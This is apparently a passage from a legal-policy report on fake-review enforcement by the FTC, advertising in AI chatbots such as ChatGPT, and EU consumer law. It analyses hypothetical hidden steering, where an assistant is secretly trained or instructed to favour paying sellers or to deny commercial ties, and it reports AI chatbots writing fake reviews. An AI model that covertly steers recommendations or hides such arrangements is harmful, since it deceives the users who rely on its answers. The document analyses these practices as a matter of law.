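To obtain a fine from a company for breaking the Rule, the FTC must also show that the company actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited by the Rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. This is easier to show if the agency has previously sent the company a copy of the Rule.

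The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. Federal agencies normally raise such amounts for inflation every January, but they did not in 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie attributes this to a government shutdown, which prevented publication of the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation. The figure was unchanged in July 2026, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations.

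The maximum applies to each violation, so if a court counted each of 100 fake reviews as a violation, the ceiling would be about $5.3 million. The actual penalty could be far lower, because the court also has to consider how blameworthy the company was, its previous conduct, its ability to pay and the effect on its business.

### What the Rule leaves out

The Rule covers conduct that SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FTC's final rule against fake reviews* calls "clearly deceptive", and leaves other matters to the Endorsement Guides. An influencer who really uses a mattress but hides being paid to praise it may be misleading people under Section 5, but the Rule would not necessarily apply unless the deal was for a review with a particular sentiment.

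The ban on sites falsely presented as independent is also limited to businesses whose sites cover a category that includes their own products. It would have applied to the trampoline sellers but probably not to LendEDU, which sold places in a ranking of other companies' loans and included none of its own. LendEDU's fake reviews on Trustpilot would have broken the Rule, but the FTC would still have had to rely on Section 5 alone to challenge the sale of rankings, which mattered more to borrowers.

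A similar gap could help some GEO firms. Suppose a firm owns a website on which an invented sleep expert ranks its client's mattress first. The Rule seems not to cover this website, because the firm sells no mattresses, the client does not control the site, and the expert is not posing as a customer. It would still be a straightforward case of deception under Section 5. If the firm added made-up customer reviews, the ban on creating them would apply to it directly.

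The Rule also does not make a platform liable for fake consumer reviews merely because it hosts them, but a platform that misrepresents reviews can still break Section 5. In November 2024, about two weeks after the Rule took effect, the FTC announced a case against Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform. Sitejabber had collected ratings from shoppers at the checkout, before they had received anything, and presented them as the opinions of people who had experienced the product or service. These ratings raised the average scores of the companies that used its services. The FTC brought the case under Section 5, not the new Rule, and the order did not require any payment.

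### Two years of enforcement

The FTC first used the Rule as a minor charge in a larger fraud case. In February 2025 it sued Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities and credit repair. The *GrowthCave Complaint* lists the Rule last, after Section 5, a rule on business opportunities and a law on credit repair. The FTC alleged that one defendant was reusing fake testimonials to sell a similar service under another name, according to *FTC Takes Action to Stop Sprawling ‘Growth Cave’ Business Opportunity*. The agency also alleged that Growth Cave had made false claims about its AI software. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the case was resolved by February 2026.

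On 22 December 2025, FTC staff sent warning letters to ten companies. The published template, the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), does not name the companies but gives examples of the conduct that prompted the letters, such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. According to the lawyer Mon (2025), staff based their suspicions on consumer complaints and information the companies had supplied, and each company had five days to respond. Staff had not formally found that any of the companies had broken the Rule.

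The letters carried no direct penalty, but they make a later fine easier to impose, since a company that has received one can hardly claim not to know about the Rule. They did little as public exposure. Shoppers could not avoid companies whose names the FTC had removed, and competitors could not tell how close their own conduct came to the recipients'. DLA Piper (2025) read the letters as a sign that the agency would now pursue fake reviews directly, not just when it came across them in other investigations. In the same month, though, the FTC withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write reviews.

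The first detailed case came on 13 April 2026 and involved TruHeight, which sold gummies, capsules and protein shakes that supposedly made children grow taller, including a $120 kit. Testimonials on its website described children who had grown up to six inches in a year. Ferguson and Meador (2026), in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, criticised the evidence for these claims, which was a single company-funded study of one product.

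The FTC alleged that TruHeight employees had written several thousand five-star reviews that the company's website attributed to customers. TruHeight also gave customers free or discounted products in return for five-star reviews on its own site and elsewhere. Bots with fake profiles added friendly comments to its Facebook and Instagram pages. Smith, of the watchdog Truth in Advertising, says AI chatbots generated some of the fabricated reviews.

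TruHeight and its two founders accepted a $4 million judgment. Because they could not afford the full amount, the FTC suspended the rest after they paid $750,000. Ferguson and Meador describe the money as redress for consumers, so it was not a fine. The case also shows that a new rule can at first cover little of a company's conduct. The fake reviews stayed on TruHeight's website until at least November 2024, only weeks after the Rule took effect, and the law firm Nelson Mullins notes that the charges under the Rule concerned conduct after it took effect. Most of the company's earlier conduct fell under Section 5.

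A month later, on 11 May 2026, the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which advertised local repair businesses nationwide. The government asked for fines, and the Justice Department filed the suit because the FTC normally has to refer penalty cases to it. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the complaint describes a company with no technicians of its own that took customers' money and then looked for someone else to do the work, often without success.

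Premium Home Service allegedly set up over 15,000 profiles for made-up local businesses on Google's search and map services, according to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*. The owner, employees and relatives posted five-star reviews of these businesses, and the company bought more. The FTC alleged that they did so to dilute genuine one-star reviews from customers. Minnesota filed a separate suit on similar grounds.

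This scheme resembles planted content. The seller used Google to deceive people, placing so many false profiles there that a search for a nearby plumber could return several of them. But investigators could trace calls and payments from thousands of profiles back to one company, which they would often be unable to do with planted articles.

The largest recent settlement involving reviews is with the fashion retailer Shein, which agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million. The FTC alleged that Shein automatically approved certain four- and five-star reviews while putting those with one to three stars through extra checks, according to Radar Digital's *FTC formalizes US$ 100 million settlement with Shein* (2026). The agency also alleged that Shein left out reviews of items that customers had returned. Shein has not admitted liability, and *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade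 Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company still disagrees with parts of the FTC's account. As of late November, a judge had not yet approved the order.

Much of the $100 million case was about late deliveries, poor customer service and false claims about suppliers and cotton, so the sum can't be attributed to suppressed reviews alone. Similarly, in an earlier case, the shoe seller Hey Dude paid $1.95 million over suppressed reviews and breaches of the FTC's rule on mail and internet orders, according to the FTC. Combining claims in this way helps the agency because a breach of an older rule can allow it to recover money even where the law on reviews is less certain.

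All these defendants were promoting their own businesses or products. None was an independent publisher selling places in a ranking, as LendEDU had been, or a firm that wrote reviews for others. The FTC has so far used the Rule where the deception was crude and the reviews were closely linked to the seller.

### Did any of this reduce fake reviews?

Economists have learned much about the market for fake reviews, but mostly from the actions of platforms. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. A typical recruit bought the product, left five stars and got the money back. The products' ratings and sales rose, but only briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially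 for new products. This suggests that many of the sellers were hiding poor quality rather than just helping good products find their first customers.

Amazon deleted many of the purchased reviews, but on average only after more than 100 days, when a seller could already have made its profit. The study also used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that the manipulation caused sales to rise. Platform action can therefore hurt sellers who buy reviews, but only if it comes quickly.

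Making reviews harder to fake also seems to help. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anybody could post, with those on Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it. Hotels with an independent competitor next door had a larger share of very bad reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, as one would expect if those competitors were writing some of them. The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not identify individual fakes, but a hotel's real faults should have shown up on both sites.

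Platforms' own figures are less informative. Amazon reported blocking more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. The figure may reflect better detection, more attempts or both, and it does not measure how many fakes got through.

The best example of a regulator's influence comes from Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority pressed Facebook over groups where people traded fake reviews. Facebook promised in January 2020 to do more and removed 188 groups. The authority soon found that the trade was continuing and intervened again. By April 2021 Facebook had removed about 16,000 groups. The regulator achieved a large result by targeting the marketplace instead of individual sellers, but it had to check whether Facebook had kept its first promise. The number of groups removed also does not show how many traders moved to another service.

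No comparable evidence shows that the FTC's cases have reduced the total number of fake reviews. The Consumer Review Rule is two years old and the FTC has used it in only a few public cases, so an effect would be hard to separate from changes in detection or in the use of AI to write reviews. The height supplements are not an encouraging example because, as Smith points out, the FTC had acted against HeightMax, which had an almost identical sales pitch, 20 years before it acted against TruHeight.

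Fake reviews can also be profitable despite the risk of a penalty. Suppose a company expects to earn $100,000 from them and puts the chance of an enforcement case at 1%. The reviews would be worth buying unless the company expected such a case to cost it more than $10 million. The Rule's maximum penalties could reach that amount with about 190 violations, but TruHeight paid $750,000 in a case involving several thousand allegedly fake reviews.

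## Does US law reach a chatbot that favours advertisers?

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon start testing ads in ChatGPT, a few weeks after denying that it was doing so. Markey (2026), a US senator, set out the company's promises in a letter to its chief executive. Ads would be clearly labelled and separate from the answers, and would not influence what ChatGPT wrote. They would not appear in conversations about health, mental health or politics. Users could switch off personalised ads, and OpenAI would not show ads to anyone who said they were under 18 or whom its system predicted to be under 18.

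The first ads appeared in February. They showed a company's name, logo and link in a "sponsored" section below the chat, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users see ads, while Plus and Pro subscribers do not. In January, OpenAI also planned to show ads to users of Go, its cheapest subscription.

By the end of August, the business was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That was ten times the rate reported after its first six weeks. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers to date and a total of 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83, but its own September count of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89.

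In October, OpenAI also announced a test of picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes this as advertising in the processing time between prompts. OpenAI repeated that ads do not influence answers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

A language model helps to choose the ads. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that it works out what the user wants over several turns of the conversation and runs an auction among advertisers. So the conversation influences the ad, but OpenAI promises no influence in the other direction.

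OpenAI's rivals have chosen differently. Microsoft has shown ads in Copilot since 2023, when it was still called Bing Chat, and puts them below the answers. Google runs ads in AI Overviews but denied a December 2025 report that it had told advertisers to expect them in Gemini in 2026. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Any of these policies could change as abruptly as OpenAI's did.

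### A promise the FTC can test

OpenAI reassures its users that "Ads do not influence answers", which is a factual claim about its product. If the claim were false, it would easily meet the Section 5 test for deception. Sayyed (2026), a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the agency presumes an express claim to be material. The FTC brought a case against LendEDU, a loan comparison site that sold places in its rankings, over a very similar promise.

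The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim. OpenAI should therefore be able to show, for example, that ChatGPT recommends the same mattresses whether or not their makers advertise. It would not need such evidence for a slogan like "Meet your thinking partner", which Sayyed regards as puffery (praise too vague for anyone to take literally).

It is less clear whether the promise covers indirect influence. Suppose OpenAI discovered that long product comparisons bring in more advertising money, and trained ChatGPT to write more of them. Advertising would then have shaped the answers, even though no advertiser had bought a better ranking. A reasonable user could well think this broke the promise, and under the FTC's approach a company is responsible for every reasonable reading of its words.

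A provider that does not promise neutral answers is harder to sue. The FTC would have to show that an assistant implies neutrality simply by answering a question. In July 2026, the agency proposed to say roughly that.

### The theory of hidden objectives

The FTC released its proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems on 1 July 2026, after a 2-0 vote. President Trump had told the agency to write one in an executive order of December 2025. The trade site PPC Land sets out the argument:

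1. AI companies have marketed their systems as tools that try to give the best answer they can.
2. Users believe this and rely on the answers.
3. A company that secretly trains or configures its system to pursue some other aim therefore misleads them.

For the second step, the FTC cites a figure of over 90% for users who do not check what an AI system tells them. That figure may be too high for shopping, since nearly all the AI users in L.E.K. Consulting's survey checked before they bought.

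Under the statement, the FTC does not count it as deception when an assistant invents a fact because of its technical limits. The agency is concerned with deliberate design choices, though the law firm Steptoe explains that the developer's motive makes no difference.

A company can avoid liability by telling users what its system is really for. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a notice that appears once and is then moved to the fine print. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

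Concerns other than advertising prompted the FTC's statement. Its examples include a developer that trains its model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts, and a company that alters answers to comply with Colorado's law on AI discrimination. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides a state law that forces a company to deceive its customers.

### Does it cover commercial steering?

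The reasoning also applies if the hidden aim is money. Inside Privacy reads the theory as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". Sayyed complains that the examples all point in one political direction, and argues that the principle must apply to all undisclosed steering or to none. A secret instruction to favour partner brands would then need the same disclosure as a secret political one.

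Commercial steering should be an easier case for the FTC than bias about history or discrimination, because the agency has treated hidden payments as material for decades and would not have to decide whose view is right.

The advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes the FTC's target as steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users. But "What is the best mattress?" has no single correct answer, so a provider could reply that its favourite is as defensible as any other. Sayyed would limit the theory to things that can be verified, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. An undisclosed preference for paying sellers would probably still be covered, because the deception concerns how the assistant chose, and whether payment influenced that choice is a question of fact.

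Users' expectations are a bigger problem. The statement concedes that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. Some people may assume a free assistant earns money from the shops it mentions. Sayyed argues that the FTC would need surveys or similar evidence about each company's users. A survey like the 2002 one about search engines' listing fees would help.

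### What the critics say

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, want the FTC to withdraw the statement. They compare the statement to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a disclaimer. They argue that it would make the government the judge of what is accurate, which the First Amendment forbids.

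Their objection is much weaker against a case about advertising. They accept that the FTC can police what AI companies claim about their products. They also suggest that a law requiring providers to publish their system prompts might be constitutional, because the text already exists and providers would not have to endorse the government's opinion of it. In one 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants favoured some transparency of this kind. Publishing the prompts would expose an instruction to prefer partner brands, but not a preference trained into the model.

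The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that the providers never promised perfect accuracy. OpenAI warns in its own materials that accuracy "will never reach 100%". This is a fair answer to a complaint about mistakes, but not to one about secret favouritism, because a warning that answers may be wrong doesn't tell users that the errors consistently favour advertisers.

Few of these critics defend the section on state law. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that only Congress, not an agency policy statement, can override state AI laws. Sayyed and ICLE also reject the FTC's argument, and Sayyed notes that a company can usually obey both a state law and Section 5 by disclosing what it does.

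He also criticises the evidence for the claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts, which is one second-hand news report about an employee's remarks. He suggests that the FTC first use its Section 6(b) powers to find out what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether steering happens. Such a study could easily include commercial steering, about which outsiders know equally little.

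The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 31 August, a month after comments closed, and there has been no sign of a final version since. A final version would have little legal effect, because a policy statement is normally "the least binding form of guidance" from an agency, according to the law firm BCLP. Companies would learn how the FTC interprets Section 5, but the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

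### Rytr and the makers of tools

The statement cites the FTC's treatment of Rytr as evidence that the agency is careful not to burden AI companies. Rytr sold an AI writing tool with dozens of functions, one of which wrote testimonials and reviews. A subscriber typed a few words, and the tool produced a detailed review, often with specifics the subscriber had not supplied.

The FTC filed its complaint in September 2024, alleging that some Rytr subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews and others tens of thousands. It charged Rytr with giving customers the means to deceive shoppers. It also charged that offering the service was unfair because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews, harming consumers and honest competitors. The FTC alleged that the review function had little or no legitimate use.

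Rytr settled without paying anything. The order banned it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose, but didn't restrict the rest of its writing tool. The Commission approved the settlement by three votes to two and made it final that December.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented with Melissa Holyoak. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts Ferguson's argument that an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid. Ferguson also argued that the FTC was stretching its authority by punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool, and he objected that the complaint did not identify any fake review that a Rytr customer had posted. An honest customer could use the same tool to write about a real experience.

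Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and on 22 December that year the FTC set the order aside. The agency concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The White House had told agencies to reconsider such enforcement theories from the previous administration.

The dissent was right that generating a review is not the same as posting one. But Section 5 also covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need tens of thousands of reviews. The warning about innovation also seems overstated, because the order affected one function of one product.

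For now, the FTC is unlikely to sue a company merely because its software can write planted content. It can still sue a GEO firm that writes fake reviews itself, because that firm breaks the Consumer Review Rule directly. Because the reversal was the agency's decision and not a court's, a future Commission could return to the original theory, and state attorneys general need not follow the current one.

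An assistant's provider should not rely much on Rytr either, because a provider that instructs its assistant to favour certain sellers is using the tool as well as making it. At an event in September 2026, Ferguson said that if somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He was talking about AI agents involved in security incidents, and Zweifel-Keegan takes him to mean that companies answer for what their agents do.

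### Proposals in Congress

Markey sent letters to OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI's announcement. He warned that a seller could pay a developer to train its model more heavily on certain commercial content, and users might have no way of knowing. OpenAI's promise of separate, labelled ads covers this hidden steering only if the word "influence" in that promise includes training.

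He therefore asked OpenAI whether it had made, or intended to make, any advertising agreement that would affect how ChatGPT is trained or what it recommends. He also asked what OpenAI would tell users about such an agreement and how it would check that its disclosures worked. The companies had until 12 February to reply. A letter from a single senator cannot compel an answer, but a written reply would give the FTC another specific statement to test.

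Magaziner (2026), in *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, a House bill dated August 2026, would turn many of these questions into legal duties. It applies to anyone who runs a chatbot or an AI search summary with more than 50,000 monthly users. The provider would have to disclose when:

- a response mentions or recommends a product under a commercial arrangement, even if the user did not ask for a recommendation
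- an arrangement influences general advice, including by leaving a brand out
- a third party has supplied or paid for the system prompt, training data or retrieved source behind a response
- the response contains an affiliate link or referral code.

The disclosure would have to name the kind of relationship, appear with or before the content, and be visible without scrolling. It would also have to stay attached if the user saved or shared the conversation. A voice assistant could not lower its volume for the disclosure.

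The bill would prohibit presenting sponsored content as the result of the AI's own unpaid reasoning. It would also ban telling an assistant to deny a commercial relationship when a user asks about one. Providers would have to keep an internal register of every arrangement that influences responses, so an investigator who suspected hidden steering would at least know which document to demand. They would also have to let users ask whether such an arrangement applied to any answer they had received.

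The FTC would enforce the act like one of its own rules, so the agency could seek redress and civil penalties for a first breach. State attorneys general could sue too, except while a federal case against the same company over the same violation was pending. An injured user could claim actual losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could triple the $1,000 if the provider had acted knowingly. One hidden arrangement that injured a million users could in theory cost a provider $1 billion before any tripling.

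The drafting has some problems. A "commercial arrangement" requires an exchange of money, data or something else of value, so a provider that steered users towards its own products might not be covered. The duty concerning retrieved sources also does not clearly require the provider to be a party to the arrangement. If a mattress maker paid a GEO firm for an article and the assistant used it, the provider might have to disclose a deal it did not know about.

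The bill is not law, and the published text still leaves its number blank. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. If it passed, it would take effect a year later.

### The mattress in court

Under existing law, the answer depends on how the mattress got into the recommendation.

**(a) Paid placement.** If the mattress appears below the answer with a label that users notice and understand, the provider has done nothing wrong. If the paid mention appears in the answer without a label, the FTC has a strong case under its policy on disguised advertising. It would have a second case against OpenAI, which would have broken its promise.

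A free speech defence would probably fail. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, the government can also generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, such as who paid for an advertisement.

**(b) Hidden steering.** A provider that secretly favours its partners can make a better First Amendment argument. In *Search King v. Google*, a federal court treated search results as opinions about the significance of websites. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), another court found that a search engine's choice of results was protected editorial judgment. The Supreme Court extended similar protection to social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), although Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that choices made by AI might be different. ICLE argues that a chatbot's answers deserve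 at least as much protection as search results.

But none of those cases gave a company the right to lie about how it made its choices. The plaintiffs in *Search King* and *Zhang* objected to the results themselves, whereas the FTC would be objecting to a false impression of independence. The provider could keep favouring its partners as long as it said so. Even ICLE accepts careful, fact-specific cases over misleading marketing claims. The agency would have a good case if the provider had promised neutrality and a much less certain one if it had said nothing. Either way, it would first have to prove the steering, and it could not obtain a fine for a first breach of Section 5 alone.

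**(c) Planted content.** The maker and the GEO firm are liable, but the provider may not know about their deal. FDD, a national security think tank, observes in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the FTC's proposal concentrates on manipulation by AI companies themselves. An assistant repeating a planted article is closer to an ordinary error than to manipulation.

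The provider could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This protects a search engine that links to the planted article. A service loses this protection if it helped to create or develop the content, even in part, and an assistant writes its own sentences. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the law for this reason. Protection is probably most likely for a short quotation with a link and least likely for a recommendation that blends text from five pages.

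Even if the provider lost immunity, the FTC would still need to show that the provider itself had deceived someone. OpenAI says that its shopping research avoids spammy sites, so the FTC might have a case if OpenAI knew that its filters were failing and kept making the claim.

**(d) Agent commission.** An undisclosed commission looks much like any other hidden material connection. Section 230 should give the provider little protection. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court refused immunity to a company that ran a network of paid marketers, some of whom sold weight-loss products through fake news sites. The court held the company responsible for its own part in the deception, although others had written the sites.

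Shopping agents give the FTC a second possible theory, which is unfairness. If an agent buys a $900 mattress because the seller pays a higher commission, when an identical one was available for $700, the buyer loses $200. Across 10,000 such buyers, the loss is $2 million. The FTC could argue that this practice is unfair because users who delegate the search cannot reasonably avoid a loss they never see. ICLE warns that unfairness claims against chatbots would treat speech itself as the injury, but the injury in this case is an overpayment.

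## How does EU law treat hidden advertising and fake reviews, and how well is it enforced?

EU law bans some practices in all circumstances, including hidden payments for editorial praise or for a higher place in search results. For these practices, authorities do not have to argue case by case that a hidden payment misleads reasonable people, as the FTC usually must in the United States. Enforcement is weaker than the law. National authorities do most of it, and their own checks have found that most influencers and many websites with reviews do not fully follow the rules.

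### How the Directive works

The EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005. A directive binds member states rather than companies, so each state has written these rules into its own law. Member states cannot make the rules stricter, except in a few areas such as financial services.

The broadest rule, known as the general clause, bans practices that fall short of the care a consumer may reasonably expect from an honest trader and are likely to significantly distort the average consumer's decisions. If a trader can foresee that a practice will mainly affect people who are vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity, the test is how it would affect an average member of that group. This could matter for hidden advertising. *Regulating influencer marketing in the European Union* (Niestadt, 2025) lists younger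 people, people on lower incomes and people who know little about finance among those who are particularly receptive to influencers.

More specific rules cover misleading actions and omissions. A true statement can be a misleading action if its overall presentation deceives people, for example about the trader's motives. An omission is misleading if it hides information that the average consumer needs. Failing to reveal that a message is commercial also counts, unless the context makes it obvious. In either case, the authority has to show that the practice is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, which can include deciding against a product.

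Since 2022, companies that let consumers search for products from different sellers have also had to explain the main factors behind the ranking and how much each one matters. This duty does not apply to online search engines, which have similar requirements under a separate 2019 EU regulation.

The UCPD also makes cases easier to bring. A court or authority can order a company to stop without proof that anybody lost money or that the company meant to mislead. It can also require a company to support its factual claims with evidence, and treat the claims as false if the evidence is inadequate. This could help against hidden steering. For example, an authority that doubted OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers could ask OpenAI to show that the promise was true, without first having to find a secret instruction.

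### The blacklist

For the practices in Annex I, the blacklist, an authority does not have to prove any effect on consumers. EU Monitor, a website that follows EU legislation, counts 35 of them. Five are relevant to bought recommendations:

| Entry | Banned practice | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 11 | Using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for it | A magazine praises a mattress in return for money from the maker | 2005 |
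| Point 11a | Giving search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking | A comparison site secretly sells first place | 2019 reform |
| Point 22 | Posing as a consumer, or hiding that one is acting for business purposes | The maker's staff review the mattress as if they were customers | 2005 |
| Point 23b | Stating that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check | A shop labels every review "verified" but checks none | 2019 reform |
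| Point 23c | Submitting or commissioning fake reviews or endorsements, or misrepresenting real ones, to promote products | A GEO firm invents satisfied sleepers | 2019 reform |

The reform's new entries have applied since 28 May 2022. Together with the older ones, they cover some conduct that the US Consumer Review Rule seems to miss. For example, point 22 probably applies to a GEO firm's website on which an invented sleep expert ranks a client's mattress first, because the firm creates the impression that the site has no commercial purpose.

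### What counts as payment

In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered whether point 11 covers praise given in exchange for something other than money. The fashion magazine *Grazia* had published an article inviting its readers to a private shopping night at the German department store Peek & Cloppenburg. As *#Paidpartnership Means More than Money* explains, the store paid no money for the article but supplied copyright-protected pictures of goods that would be on sale at the event. A rival clothing retailer, also called Peek & Cloppenburg, sued.

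The Court ruled that payment can take any form that has economic value, including free use of protected pictures. Otherwise, advertisers could avoid the ban on hidden advertising by paying in kind. But there has to be a definite link between what the trader provides and the publication.

On this reasoning, a free mattress given in exchange for an article is a payment. A free mattress sent to a blogger who has promised nothing is harder to classify, because the link between the gift and any article is less definite. The same reasoning might apply to a seller that gave an AI provider valuable data in return for better placement, but the Court was interpreting the ban on disguised editorial content and did not rule on search results.

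The case also shows the value of letting competitors sue, because no public authority had to notice the article, fund a case or decide that one fashion event was worth its time. A mattress maker that kept losing recommendations to a rival would have a similar incentive to sue, though it would still need some evidence of a payment.

### Italy's cases against chatbots

The UCPD applies to traders, so an authority has to establish that the company behind a free chatbot is a trader. In April 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek over hallucinations, which are false or invented statements presented as fact. DeepSeek's chat window carried only a short notice that the text was AI-generated and "for reference only", and the notice was in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

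The AGCM (2025) treated DeepSeek as a trader although the chatbot was free and the company had run no advertising campaigns in Italy. It reasoned that choosing one chatbot over another is a commercial decision, and that people need to know about the risk of errors to choose well. In its opening letter, the authority added that the lack of a warning could affect the decisions people later make based on the answers.

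DeepSeek agreed to:

- show a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box and on the registration page
- add another warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance
- translate its terms of use into Italian
- work on reducing hallucinations.

The AGCM made these commitments binding in December 2025 and closed the case without finding an infringement. If DeepSeek breaks them, it risks a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million. As PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) points out, DeepSeek has to report that it has carried out the measures but does not have to show that its model makes fewer errors.

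The authority closed two similar cases in early 2026, against the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several companies' chatbots. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026), NOVA AI's operator also agreed to make clear that the service only passes on the chatbots' answers, without combining or processing them.

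None of the three cases concerned advertising, and there seems to be no public European case yet about an assistant that secretly favours sellers. But the reasoning in the three cases easily extends to such an assistant. If users need to know before choosing a chatbot that it makes mistakes, they surely also need to know that it favours companies that pay. No court has tested this reasoning, because all three companies settled. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, a summary by advertising lawyers, also notes that the DeepSeek decision imposes no obligations on other providers.

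### Is an answer a search result?

Point 11a is the blacklist entry that best fits a paid mattress recommendation from an AI assistant, but it covers only search results. Italian regulators have already disagreed over whether a chatbot is a search engine. Their dispute was about who should enforce which law, but their arguments are also relevant to the blacklist.

The AGCM had to ask Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion on the DeepSeek case. AGCOM declined to give one in *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025). It reasoned that DeepSeek functions as a search engine, because it searches the web and combines material from many sites into one answer, and that the case therefore belonged under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, which AGCOM enforces in Italy.

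The AGCM disagreed and tested the comparison by typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song of that name by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. DeepSeek searches the web only if the user turns that function on, and even then it may answer some questions from its training alone. The AGCM added that the DSA leaves consumer law in force, so its case could proceed even if AGCOM was right.

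The test shows only that DeepSeek is not always a search engine. It does not show whether DeepSeek is one when somebody asks for the best mattress and it reads five web pages before answering. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that such a service should be judged by its function, and that synthesised answers should be treated as search even though they are not a list of links.

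On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", as announced in its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*.

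However, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people do not use ChatGPT mainly for search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and it is still unclear how far the designation affects conversations that do not involve a web search.

The designation does not bind a court interpreting the UCPD, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's web-based answers are not search results. The UCPD's definition of "ranking" also weakens that argument, because it covers the relative prominence of products whatever technology a trader uses to present them. For example, a reply that names one mattress and omits forty others makes that mattress more prominent than the rest.

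An answer that comes only from the model's training is less clearly a search result. The same question could therefore produce a search result when the assistant checks the web and arguably not when it doesn't, and most users would not notice the difference.

The UCPD exempts search engines from its duty to explain rankings. If OpenAI counts as a search engine provider, it could therefore become subject to the ban on undisclosed paid results without having to explain its rankings. A shopping assistant that searches only one marketplace's products would probably have to comply with both the ban and the duty.

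### The mattress under EU law

The rules apply differently to each of the four routes by which a mattress can get into an answer:

| Route | Most useful rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Paid placement | Ban on undisclosed paid search results (point 11a) | Whether the answer is a search result |
| (b) Hidden steering | Misleading actions and omissions | Proving the preference and its likely effect on consumers |
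| (c) Planted content | Bans on fake reviews, disguised editorial content and hidden business purposes | Finding the maker and the GEO firm; the provider may be innocent |
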